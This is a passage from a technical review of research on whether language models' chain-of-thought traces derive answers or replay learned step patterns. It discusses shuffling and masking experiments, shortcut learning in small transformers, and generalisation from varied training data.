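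Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, dealt with this by keeping only problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without a trace. They also removed any step that gave away the answer alone. They then took the shortest opening part of the trace that was enough for the model to answer correctly, and deleted steps from it as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five. On average, 18% to 43% of the steps remained, depending on the model, the problems and the method of choosing steps to delete.

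Even when a model needs its trace, it can extract the answer without most of the steps, though it may have needed those steps to write the later ones. In the letter problem, "C holds, so D holds" is enough for a reader, but a model that derives C must establish B first. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), which looks for the smallest set of steps that preserves a model's prediction, likewise does not claim that deleting written steps reveals the model's internal computation.

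### Why the model must answer at once

A model given a damaged trace and no limit on output length may solve the problem again. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in three models, OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, using traces that each model had written itself. The problems came from AIME 2025 (math problems with whole-number answers up to 999), CodeElo (competitive programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each).

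When the researchers deleted the whole trace and let the models continue freely, OLMo still solved 28.3% of the AIME problems and DeepSeek 46.3%. When they added the words "Thus, the answer is" to force an immediate answer, both scored zero. With the trace intact, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy. Forced answers are therefore a better measure of what a model takes from the trace, though a model can still get some answers right without it. On the science questions, the models scored between 36% and 47% with no trace, compared with 25% for random guessing.

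von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how much new reasoning can take place when models continue freely. They interrupted the traces of nine reasoning models, inserted random characters, false facts or unrelated text, among other changes, and let the models carry on. In most conditions, the models recovered almost every time. But irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the trace more than 200% longer, so the models weren't just reading answers off what remained.

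### Shuffled lines, words and tokens

Chen, Liao and colleagues report that shuffling the lines of a trace lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point across all three models and all three types of problem, but their detailed results don't support this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to answer immediately.

| Problems | Model | Original trace | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No trace |
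|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo | OLMo | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | OLMo | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
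| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |

The claim is true for five of the nine rows. On code, OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9. Each code score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so OLMo's loss is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's loss on code and OLMo's on science were each about 2.5 points and could be noise.

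The type of answer probably explains why code is different. The answer to an AIME problem can fit on one line, which means the same thing wherever it appears in the trace. The answer to a programming problem is a whole program, so shuffling the lines of the trace also scrambles any draft of that program.

Shuffling all the words of a trace made no real difference to OLMo and DeepSeek on AIME, but it lowered GPT-OSS's score by 29 points. On code, OLMo did worse with shuffled words than with no trace. Shuffling tokens, which breaks words into fragments, removed most of the benefit of the trace in every case.

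Chen, Liao and colleagues also tested the base version of OLMo, which has only been pretrained. It scored 78.3% on AIME with the original trace and 78.7% with the lines shuffled. They conclude that models learn to tolerate disorder during pretraining rather than during fine-tuning for reasoning. This seems right for mathematics, although pretraining for the Olmo 3 family already included some traces. On code, shuffling lowered the base version's score by 15 points, a larger drop than the fine-tuned version's.

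### Hiding digits, words and the answer

Chen, Liao and colleagues masked different parts of GPT-OSS's AIME traces with black squares to find out which parts matter. In some conditions, they also removed the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model could not see | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Letters in the trace | 96.0 | 90.6 |
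| Stated answer | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Letters and stated answer | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| Letters and question | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Letters, question and stated answer | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| All digits | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The drop to zero without digits could come from losing the calculations or from losing the stated answer, because AIME answers are numbers and masking all digits hides both. The model had little left to extract from the trace, and it could solve only 4% of the problems without one.

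Masking only the stated answer is more informative. This lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 18 points, so on about a fifth of the problems the model would otherwise have got right, it depended on finding the answer in the text. On the rest, it could work out the answer from what remained, but this may have required very little work.

One of the problems asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. In the trace, the model shows that b + 7 must divide 56, finds the bases 21 and 49, and writes "21+49 = 70". It then checks the result several times and states the answer seven times in all. Deleting every 70 still leaves "21+49 =", so the model needs only one addition to finish, and the position of that line hardly matters.

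The order of the lines mattered much more when the words were missing. With the stated answer hidden, shuffling lowered accuracy by 2 points when the words were visible and by 16 when they were masked. When the letters and the answer were deleted instead of masked, shuffling had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 58.7% to 46.7%. Words probably help because they explain what each number is for, so without them the model has to rely more on each number's position.

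This is clearest in the condition without letters or the question, where shuffling reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0% even though the trace still contained the stated answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on which symbols are present, not where they appear, but this holds only if the model can also see the question or the words that explain the numbers.

Chen, Liao and colleagues then tested whether the model picks the most frequent candidate. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% in the original order and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with shuffled lines, which rules out simple counting. They suggest that the calculations act as constraints that point to the right answer. However, the false answer was always the same and had no calculation leading to it, so it was easy to dismiss.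 A plausible wrong answer with its own calculations would have been a harder test.

### From sentences to three-word blocks

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, looked more closely at how much a model needs the steps of a trace to be in order when it answers from that trace. A generator model wrote a trace, and a probe model received it as if it were its own earlier reply and gave the final answer. They used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, some with the same model in both roles.

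They shuffled each trace by sentence, by word, and by blocks of n consecutive words. In the letter problem, the three-word blocks are "A holds, so", "B holds. B", "holds, so C", "holds. C holds," and "so D holds." Shuffling these blocks destroys most of the argument, but the block "so D holds." still contains the conclusion.

One pairing gave these results on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

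| What the probe received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9 |
| Trace with all words shuffled | 69.6 |
| Trace with three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 |
| Trace with sentences shuffled | 83.5 |
| Original trace | 84.2 |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by less than a point. The largest loss on MMLU-Pro in any of the eight pairings was 2.7 points. More surprisingly, shuffled words alone gave the probe 19.7 of the 34.3 points it gained from the original trace.

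To measure the value of short stretches of text, Wang and Wei define gap recovery as

GR(n) = (Acc(n) − Acc(WS)) / (Acc(SS) − Acc(WS))

where Acc(n) is the accuracy with shuffled n-word blocks, WS stands for word shuffling and SS for sentence shuffling. GR is 0 if blocks of n words are no better than single words and 1 if they are as good as whole sentences. For the results above,

GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) ≈ 0.63

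so three-word blocks recovered more than half of the gap. Two-word blocks scored 75.9%, which gives a GR of 0.45. Wang and Wei call the smallest n that recovers at least half of the gap the critical window. It was two or three words in every pairing on MMLU-Pro.

Mathematics often required five-word blocks, probably because a useful piece of a calculation includes several numbers and operators. In one pairing on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, the probe scored 28.3% with shuffled words, 43.7% with three-word blocks, 58.0% with five-word blocks and 79.7% with shuffled sentences. It scored 76.7% with the original trace, so keeping the sentences in order did not measurably help there either.

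Gap recovery uses the sentence-shuffled trace as the upper limit, so it can't detect a loss from shuffling sentences. It is also unreliable when the two reference scores are close together. In one pairing on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, shuffled words gave 92.4% and shuffled sentences 93.0%, so a few different answers could change the ratio substantially.

### What the controls rule out

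To test whether the probe just copies the answer, the simplest explanation for these results, Wang and Wei deleted sentences such as "therefore the answer is C", which made up between 3% and 11% of the words. In the pairing they tested, accuracy hardly changed, even with the remaining sentences shuffled. The only statistically detectable loss was about half a point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

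This result need not conflict with the 18 points that GPT-OSS lost on AIME, because the two tests removed different things. Chen, Liao and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct number. Wang and Wei removed explicit statements of the answer but left the argument for it, which a probe can match to one of the options. Removing the sentence "the answer is C" matters little if the trace still explains why C is right and the other options are wrong.

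Wang and Wei also ran two tests for less obvious clues. When they cut more and more text from the end of the trace, accuracy fell gradually, so the useful information wasn't concentrated in a final summary. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the probe chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time.

Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic brought almost no benefit when they replaced the traces, so relevant vocabulary is not enough. But a trace differs from an encyclopedia article in more than its reasoning, because the generator wrote it to reach one particular answer. A more direct test for replay would use traces with familiar-looking steps that the premises don't support.

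In another control, Wang and Wei shuffled the words of the question instead of the trace. The probe then recovered only with much longer blocks, so the effect of shuffling depends on the text. This is probably because a question usually gives each piece of information once, while a trace often repeats it and states what follows from it.

Finally, they used activation patching to look for the effect inside the network. They ran the probe on a trace with shuffled words and replaced its internal states at the trace positions with those from a run on three-word blocks. In layers 4 to 12, this restored most of the difference in how strongly the probe favoured the right answer. It had much less effect in later layers.

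The strong effect in early layers is expected because replacing all those states is almost the same as giving the probe the other text. A comparison within the blocks is better evidence. Replacing the states at the second and third words helped more than replacing those at the first, which suggests the probe uses a word together with the words just before it. Wang and Wei conclude that models benefit from a finished trace mainly through its words and their close neighbours, and their results support this as an account of how models read a trace.

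### Order and confidence

Accuracy can stay the same even if a model becomes less certain of its answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, therefore measure how much less probable the answer becomes when the steps are out of order. For a trace s and M shuffled versions s̃₁, …, s̃_M, their score is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. They normally used two shuffled versions, each with a Kendall's tau of at most 0.3 relative to the original order.

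Yu and colleagues argue that shuffling the steps is a better test than deleting them, because deletion removes information as well as disturbing the order. To check, they inserted a sentence revealing the answer and varied its position in the trace. The score from a truncation test ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across positions, while the score from their shuffling test stayed between 0.07 and 0.12.

They then used the score in reinforcement learning, giving correct traces a higher reward the more shuffling harmed them. Gemma-3-4B reached 46.8% on five kinds of logic problem and game that it hadn't trained on, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Traces whose order matters may therefore be worth encouraging. But a high score doesn't prove that a trace is a derivation, since a learned step pattern can also have a fixed order, and shuffled text may lower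 the model's confidence just because it is unusual.

The effect on confidence also seems too small or too uniform to matter when choosing among a model's answers. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) examines a common method that generates several answers and selects the one with the highest confidence. Shuffling the sentences of the traces left the accuracy of this selection largely unchanged.

### Reading a trace and writing one

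A model writing a trace has only the premises and the steps so far. In the number-base problem, it couldn't derive "21+49" until it had found 21 and 49. A finished trace already contains all these results, even after its steps are shuffled. The experiments with frozen traces therefore don't show whether the order mattered when the model wrote the steps.

These tests also don't distinguish derivation from replay. If a model replays a recipe that happens to fit the problem, the trace can contain the same intermediate results as a derivation, and a reader can extract the answer from either trace whatever order the steps are in. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only extraction, but suggest models might be able to generate steps in parallel. A model deriving the answer could do this only for steps that don't depend on each other.

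An experiment on how a model writes its reasoning has to let the model generate steps itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from the altered step. With Gemma-2-9B, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy fell across the same three benchmarks, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

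Jia and Mu had made numerical changes to the GSM8K traces and mostly verbal changes to the others, so they also tried the reverse. Verbal changes led to errors in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while numerical changes led to errors in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The problems' difficulty for the model therefore mattered far more than the type of change. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 made fewer such errors overall.

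When an altered step leads to a wrong answer, the model probably used that step to write the later ones, as it would in a derivation, but apparently without checking it against the premises. When the answer is still right, the model may have worked out the correct step from the premises, or it may have continued a familiar solution regardless of the change. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which solutions the model was trained on, which they can control by training a model themselves.

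## Training small models on narrow or repetitive sequences

Researchers can train a small model on problems with only one premise order, or only a few combinations of steps, and then test it on problems that break the pattern.

Models trained on narrow data often repeat the pattern they learned when the problem calls for something else. With more varied data, even very small models can combine familiar steps in new ways. But some of the reported failures come from models that wrote no reasoning trace, and others come from tests that no learner could have passed.

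### How a recipe forms

Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. For a training sequence x₁, …, x_N, the penalty, or loss, is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not on how it computes them. Two rules that assign the same probabilities on every training sequence therefore have the same loss.

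If every letter problem in the training data lists its rules in forward order, a model can produce the same trace by searching for a usable rule at each step or by copying each rule's conclusion in the order listed. Both methods give the same loss, so the model may settle on whichever it learns sooner, and copying is simpler.

The same thing can happen in arithmetic. Suppose the task is to find r given p = 4, q = p + 9 and r = q + 3. Following the premises gives q = 13 and then r = 16. The shortcut of adding the listed numbers, 4 + 9 + 3, also gives 16. If the second premise is changed to q = 9 − p, then q = 5 and r = 8, but the shortcut still gives 16.

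The shortcut fails when a variable is subtracted, because the model then needs to reverse the sign of everything that went into that variable. Subtracting a number, as in q = p − 9, doesn't cause this problem, because the model can give the 9 a minus sign and still get the right result from 4 − 9 + 3.

### Stepwise arithmetic without a written trace

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small 12-layer transformer, from scratch on problems of this kind. Each training problem had one to five steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so results start again from 0 after 22 and a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

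The models had to answer without writing a trace, so the experiments show what a transformer can compute internally but not how it writes steps. To rule out recall, Lin and colleagues removed test problems whose intermediate calculations after the first step had appeared in training.

In the first experiment, all premises were in forward order. The model solved 100% of new problems of familiar length, 99% of problems with one extra step and nearly 90% of problems with two.

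Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the model computed intermediate results. One of their examples is a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, where d is 15. They compared two ways of altering it:

- With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, the first two premises change but d is still 15.
- With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, d changes to 9.

They copied states from an altered run into the original run, a small block at a time, and measured the patching effect:

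PE = (original score − patched score) / original score

Here the score is the model's raw output for the correct answer, before conversion to a probability. Lin and colleagues found that copying states from after the second step had little effect when d was unchanged. This would be expected if the model stores d and uses it to compute c, because both runs then hold the same value. The effects were concentrated at the end of each step and moved into deeper layers from one step to the next.

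A second test limited how far back each token could attend. Each step took six tokens. When a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the model failed completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once the attention window extended into the previous step.

Narrow data therefore helped the model compute step by step. When steps are in forward order, each one uses the variable from the step before, so the model can apply each operation to the latest result without searching earlier steps. This procedure is a recipe that relies on a fixed order, but it is also a correct derivation for problems in that order.

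### The subtraction shortcut

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises of the training problems, the model did much worse. On test problems with premises in random order, it solved 100% of those with two steps, 83% with three, 53% with four and 37% with five. The table shows its accuracy (in percent) by the number of steps that subtracted a variable, as in q = 9 − p.

| Problem length | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
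|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| Four steps | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Five steps | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The model trained in forward order varied only slightly in this way, even on seven-step problems. The model trained in shuffled order apparently combined the listed numbers without working out the variables in between.

This shortcut accounts for most of the model's results on long problems. After the first step, which contains only numbers, each step had a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable. A model that used only the shortcut would solve about (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of five-step problems, which is close to the observed 37%. It would also solve about 56% of three-step problems. The trained model solved 83% of those, so it must also have learned to handle some subtracted variables.

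The shortcut fails on many problems in the training data, so equal loss can't explain why it formed. The model seems to have found a rule that worked on part of the data and then failed to learn the rest. One likely reason is that shuffled premises are hard to process in a single pass, since the model must find the order of the steps as well as carry them out. But when Lin and colleagues doubled the number of layers to 24 and trained from scratch, accuracy didn't improve, so depth alone wasn't the obstacle.

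More data helped more than Lin and colleagues suggest. They tested a larger, pretrained GPT-2 on five-step problems in which all four variables were subtracted. It scored 8% in random order. Doubling the number of problem templates raised the score to 26%, and then using ten times as many five-step templates raised it to 44%. They describe such gains as slight and conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw. The model was still unreliable at 44%, but it did much better than guessing.

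These experiments also help separate reading direction from habit, the two explanations for why models prefer forward order. The model trained on shuffled premises solved 43% of five-step problems in forward order and 37% in random order, so the preference largely disappears when training doesn't encourage it. But the model learned the task far better when trained on forward order alone, which suggests that reading direction makes this order easier to learn.

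Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024, again when the models answered without writing out their steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable. The result can't be extended to models that write out each intermediate value before computing the next.

### Two operations on letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models that did write reasoning traces. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, applies two main operations to strings of letters. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. A position shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

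Each problem gives a string and the labels of two operations. For APPL with rotation followed by a shift, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The model got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations it had seen in training, but only 0.01% of the time on a new combination of the same two operations.

Zhao and colleagues scored the intermediate steps and the answers separately. The table gives the percentage that exactly matched the correct text.

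| Trained on | Tested on | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

In the first row's training data, whenever the first operation is a shift, the second is a rotation. A model can either read the second label or rotate after every shift. Both rules predict the training data perfectly, so their loss is equal. On shift–shift, rotating after every shift gives a correct intermediate step but a wrong answer. The second row's training data leave the same ambiguity, because a rotation is always followed by a shift.

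Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on rotation followed by a shift. In one of the failures they print, they asked it to rotate HUSP twice. The model wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then wrote the label for a shift instead of a rotation and shifted the string to get HFCU. It carried out both operations correctly, but the second wasn't the one in the prompt.

The 0.01% of correct answers is also a coincidence. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (about 0.006%), such as ANAN, give the same result when rotated as when shifted.

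### Wrong steps with the right answer

The last two rows of the table show the opposite error. Rotation changes each letter regardless of its position, and a shift moves each letter regardless of what it is, so the two operations commute (their order doesn't affect the result). APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN if the rotation comes first, or PPLA and then CCYN if the shift comes first.

A model trained only on rotate–shift therefore gets the right answer to a shift–rotate problem by replaying the order it knows, but its intermediate step is wrong every time. This is strong evidence of replay, though the model would have scored perfectly on a test of answers alone.

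To remove this coincidence, Zhao and colleagues added a third operation that reverses the string. The order of reversing and shifting matters, since APPL becomes ALPP if it is shifted first and PPAL if it is reversed first. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got neither the steps nor the answers right.

The models also repeated the length of their training examples. A model trained on four-letter strings returned only four letters when given the five-letter string IGLLQ. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer steps.

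Zhao and colleagues show that training on a few fixed combinations can make a model replay learned step patterns. Their wider conclusion, that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, is less secure.

### Tests without a definition

In two of the test conditions, the model had no way to work out the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models on problems with only one of the operations, then tested them on problems that included the other. The prompt doesn't explain what the operation labels mean, so a model can learn this only from training examples. Even a perfect reasoner would score 0% in these conditions.

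The tests with new letters have a similar problem. In one, the training strings contained only the letters A to M, and the test strings only N to Z. A model trained from scratch starts with no information about the alphabet, and this one had no training examples of rotating N. Shifting doesn't depend on which letters are in the string, so the model could in principle have shifted the new ones, but it failed at that too.

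Only the tests that recombine known operations are fair tests of derivation, and the model's failures on them were easy to repair. Fine-tuning on the new combination at a proportion of 0.00015 was enough for the model to generalise quickly. If this is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. The model can't have learned the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings from so few examples, so it must already have been able to carry out both operations. The new examples probably taught it to use the second label.

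Zhao and colleagues regard this kind of fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. This remains possible because they don't report whether the fine-tuned model could handle another new combination. But fine-tuning fixed the failure quickly, which suggests that the model lacked only a small part of the general procedure.

### What an upper bound can prove

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the error on new problems:

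R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on the test problems, R_train the average loss on n training examples, B the largest possible loss, and Δ the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

An upper bound on loss can show that a model does well but not that it fails. A model that had learned the general procedure would have no error on the new problems, so it would also satisfy the inequality. When the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so in that case the inequality holds for any model.

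A second theorem sets an upper bound on the chance of success, and this bound falls exponentially as problems become less familiar. However, its proof assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. Because the proof assumes this decline, only the experiments can show whether it occurs.

### Model size and the number of tasks

Size alone doesn't prevent models from replaying learned steps after narrow training. Zhao and colleagues tested models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern of failure at every size. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on new ones LLaMA3-8B got only 8.52% of the chains right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

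The small number of tasks is a more serious limitation. The training data for the main tests contained many different strings but at most three combinations of two operations, which gave a model almost no reason to learn that each label determines its own step. The pretrained models were fine-tuned on the same limited set of tasks, so their failures show what long, narrow fine-tuning does to a pretrained model, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining, with its far wider range of tasks, produces the same habit.

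### Familiar steps in unfamiliar problems

The distance between whole problems may also be the wrong measure when a model writes out its steps. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10 and addition. The problem 7 × 26 is new to the model, but a trace can break it into familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

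They split the error of such a trace into two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question even if all earlier steps were right, which is small if that question resembles the training data. The second comes from mistakes in earlier steps, which can lead the model to a different last question. This second part can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive later steps are to earlier mistakes.

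Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, derive a bound for models that learn only single steps and never see a complete solution to the test task. If a solution takes T steps of k tokens each, then

R_task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct. This is an upper bound too, but it supports a positive claim. If the model is accurate enough on each step, it must also be accurate on the whole task, however unfamiliar the combination.

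The bound assumes that the single steps in the test come from the same distribution as those in training. If they don't, an extra term accounts for the difference. Each intermediate state must also contain everything needed for the next step. In experiments with symbolic sequence operations and GSM8K problems, Liang and colleagues found that models trained with traces could generalise from shorter chains to longer ones, and that writing out the current state was crucial.

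This helps explain the failure in DataAlchemy. After the first step of a shift–shift problem, the model has written PPLA and the label for a shift, which is all it needs to continue. If it used only that text, the next step would be familiar, because it saw shifts follow rotations in training. But the original prompt is still in its context, and the training data allowed it to rely on the first label instead.

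### Joining facts learned separately

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, showed experimentally that a reasoning trace can connect facts that never appeared together in a model's training data. Their example is a question about the climate in the capital of France. An article on France gives the capital, and an article on Paris describes the climate, but few texts do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the article on Paris.

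Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data. Each data set came from a network of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, some of which directly influenced others. A training example listed the values of a few variables close to one another in the network. The researchers made sure that certain pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same example. They then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and compared the probabilities it assigned to the other variable's values with the true ones.

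If A influences C only through B, the correct probability is

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The model can estimate this by writing a value for B before it predicts C, and repeating the process several times. In the experiment, it chose for itself which variables to write, and Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten traces.

Writing intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate than answering directly, but writing irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate variables also helped little when the training examples contained nearly all the variables at once or grouped variables that had little influence on each other. With properly local examples, 70% of the traces included enough variables to account for the whole influence of the first variable on the second, compared with 34% with the wrong groupings.

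The training examples listed variables in random order and never contained both members of a test pair, so the model can't have copied a complete solution. It built a new chain from parts it had learned separately. This is good evidence that a trace can do more than repeat whole sequences from training. But the links between variables came from the training data rather than the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model follows premises stated in a problem.

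Without chain-of-thought reasoning, models often fail to combine facts they learned separately. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses why a model that learns "Tom is the parent of John" may fail to conclude that John is the child of Tom. In the simplified models it studies, training strengthens the weight from the first name to the second but not the weight in the other direction. For a similar reason, a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately has difficulty inferring directly that A leads to C.

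Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that models can learn to connect facts internally, but only under certain conditions. They trained transformers from scratch on single facts and on questions that combine two facts. The models first memorised the training data, then learned to answer questions that paired facts in new ways, if each fact had appeared in other pairs during training. Much later, they could also answer questions where the first fact had only appeared alone, but they never learned to do so when the second fact had only appeared alone.

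A written trace removes this difficulty because once the model has written the result of the first fact, it can look up the second fact in the form it learned.

### Memorising and generalising together

A model can memorise its training problems and still learn a general method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, investigated this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are of the same type. If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible. So Ann is the knight and Ben is the knave.

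Unlike the experiments with models trained from scratch, this one used pretrained models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people, from two to eight. Then they altered the training puzzles slightly, for example by replacing one person's statement so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

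where Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of them in altered form as well, its score is (90 − 40)/100, or 0.5.

On training puzzles with eight people, the score was around 50%. This is hard to explain without memorisation, because a model that had memorised nothing and solved each original or altered puzzle independently with probability a would score a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, Llama3-8B scored about 80%. They suggest that this comes from a general association of knights with honesty, so it may be a different kind of habit from memorising individual puzzles.

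As the models memorised more, they got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with a different number. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles raised its accuracy on new ones from almost zero to 52%, even though the training included only answers and no reasoning steps.

The memorisation score can rise while the model becomes more consistent. For example, a model that solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails on 80% of those after an alteration scores 0.32. If it later solves all the training puzzles and fails on only half after an alteration, it scores 0.5, although it handles changes better. Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose during training while the model failed on a smaller share of its solved puzzles after an alteration.

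The same model can recall one puzzle and work out the next, so it is hard to classify a model as one that either recalls or reasons. Xie and colleagues used the text of the puzzles, the reasoning steps and the model's answers to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after they were altered. Their predictions were better than chance but far from perfect.

### Varying the training data

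Experiments with bracket puzzles show how much depends on the variety of the training data. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with only about a million parameters on strings of correctly nested brackets. Each string describes a tree in which inner brackets branch off from outer ones. One task is to give the opening brackets on the path to the deepest point, so the answer for `(()[{}])` is `([{`.

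The trace removes one dead end at a time. In this example, the inner pair of round brackets is the shallowest one, so the first step removes it and leaves ([{}]), a single path. In Valle and Reid's second task, the model has to find the largest group of neighbouring empty brackets.

The first models were trained without traces on strings of a single depth. They were right 99.8% of the time on new strings of that depth and practically never on strings of the same length but a different depth. Their training data included a huge number of different strings, but no variation in depth.

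The models did much better after training on many depths. Valle and Reid tested them on depths left out of training, with and without traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the deepest-path task.

| Depths left out of training | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate depths | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Middle range | 80.5 | 98.0 |
| Greatest depths | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Smallest depths | 39.6 | 21.6 |

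When the missing depths lay between depths seen in training, most of the improvement came from variety in the training data, though traces also helped when the gap was wider. Outside the training range, accuracy was low with or without traces. At the smallest depths, traces lowered it further, probably because shallow trees have more dead ends to remove and so need longer traces than any in the training data.

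The benefit came from the content of the traces. When Valle and Reid replaced that content with dots, accuracy on depths between familiar ones fell below 10%. They also tried leaving out each step with a probability of 15% during training. On the deepest-path task, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.0% for the missing middle range and from 54.7% to 66.7% for the greatest depths. Skipping steps makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed sequence, although the shorter traces may also have helped.

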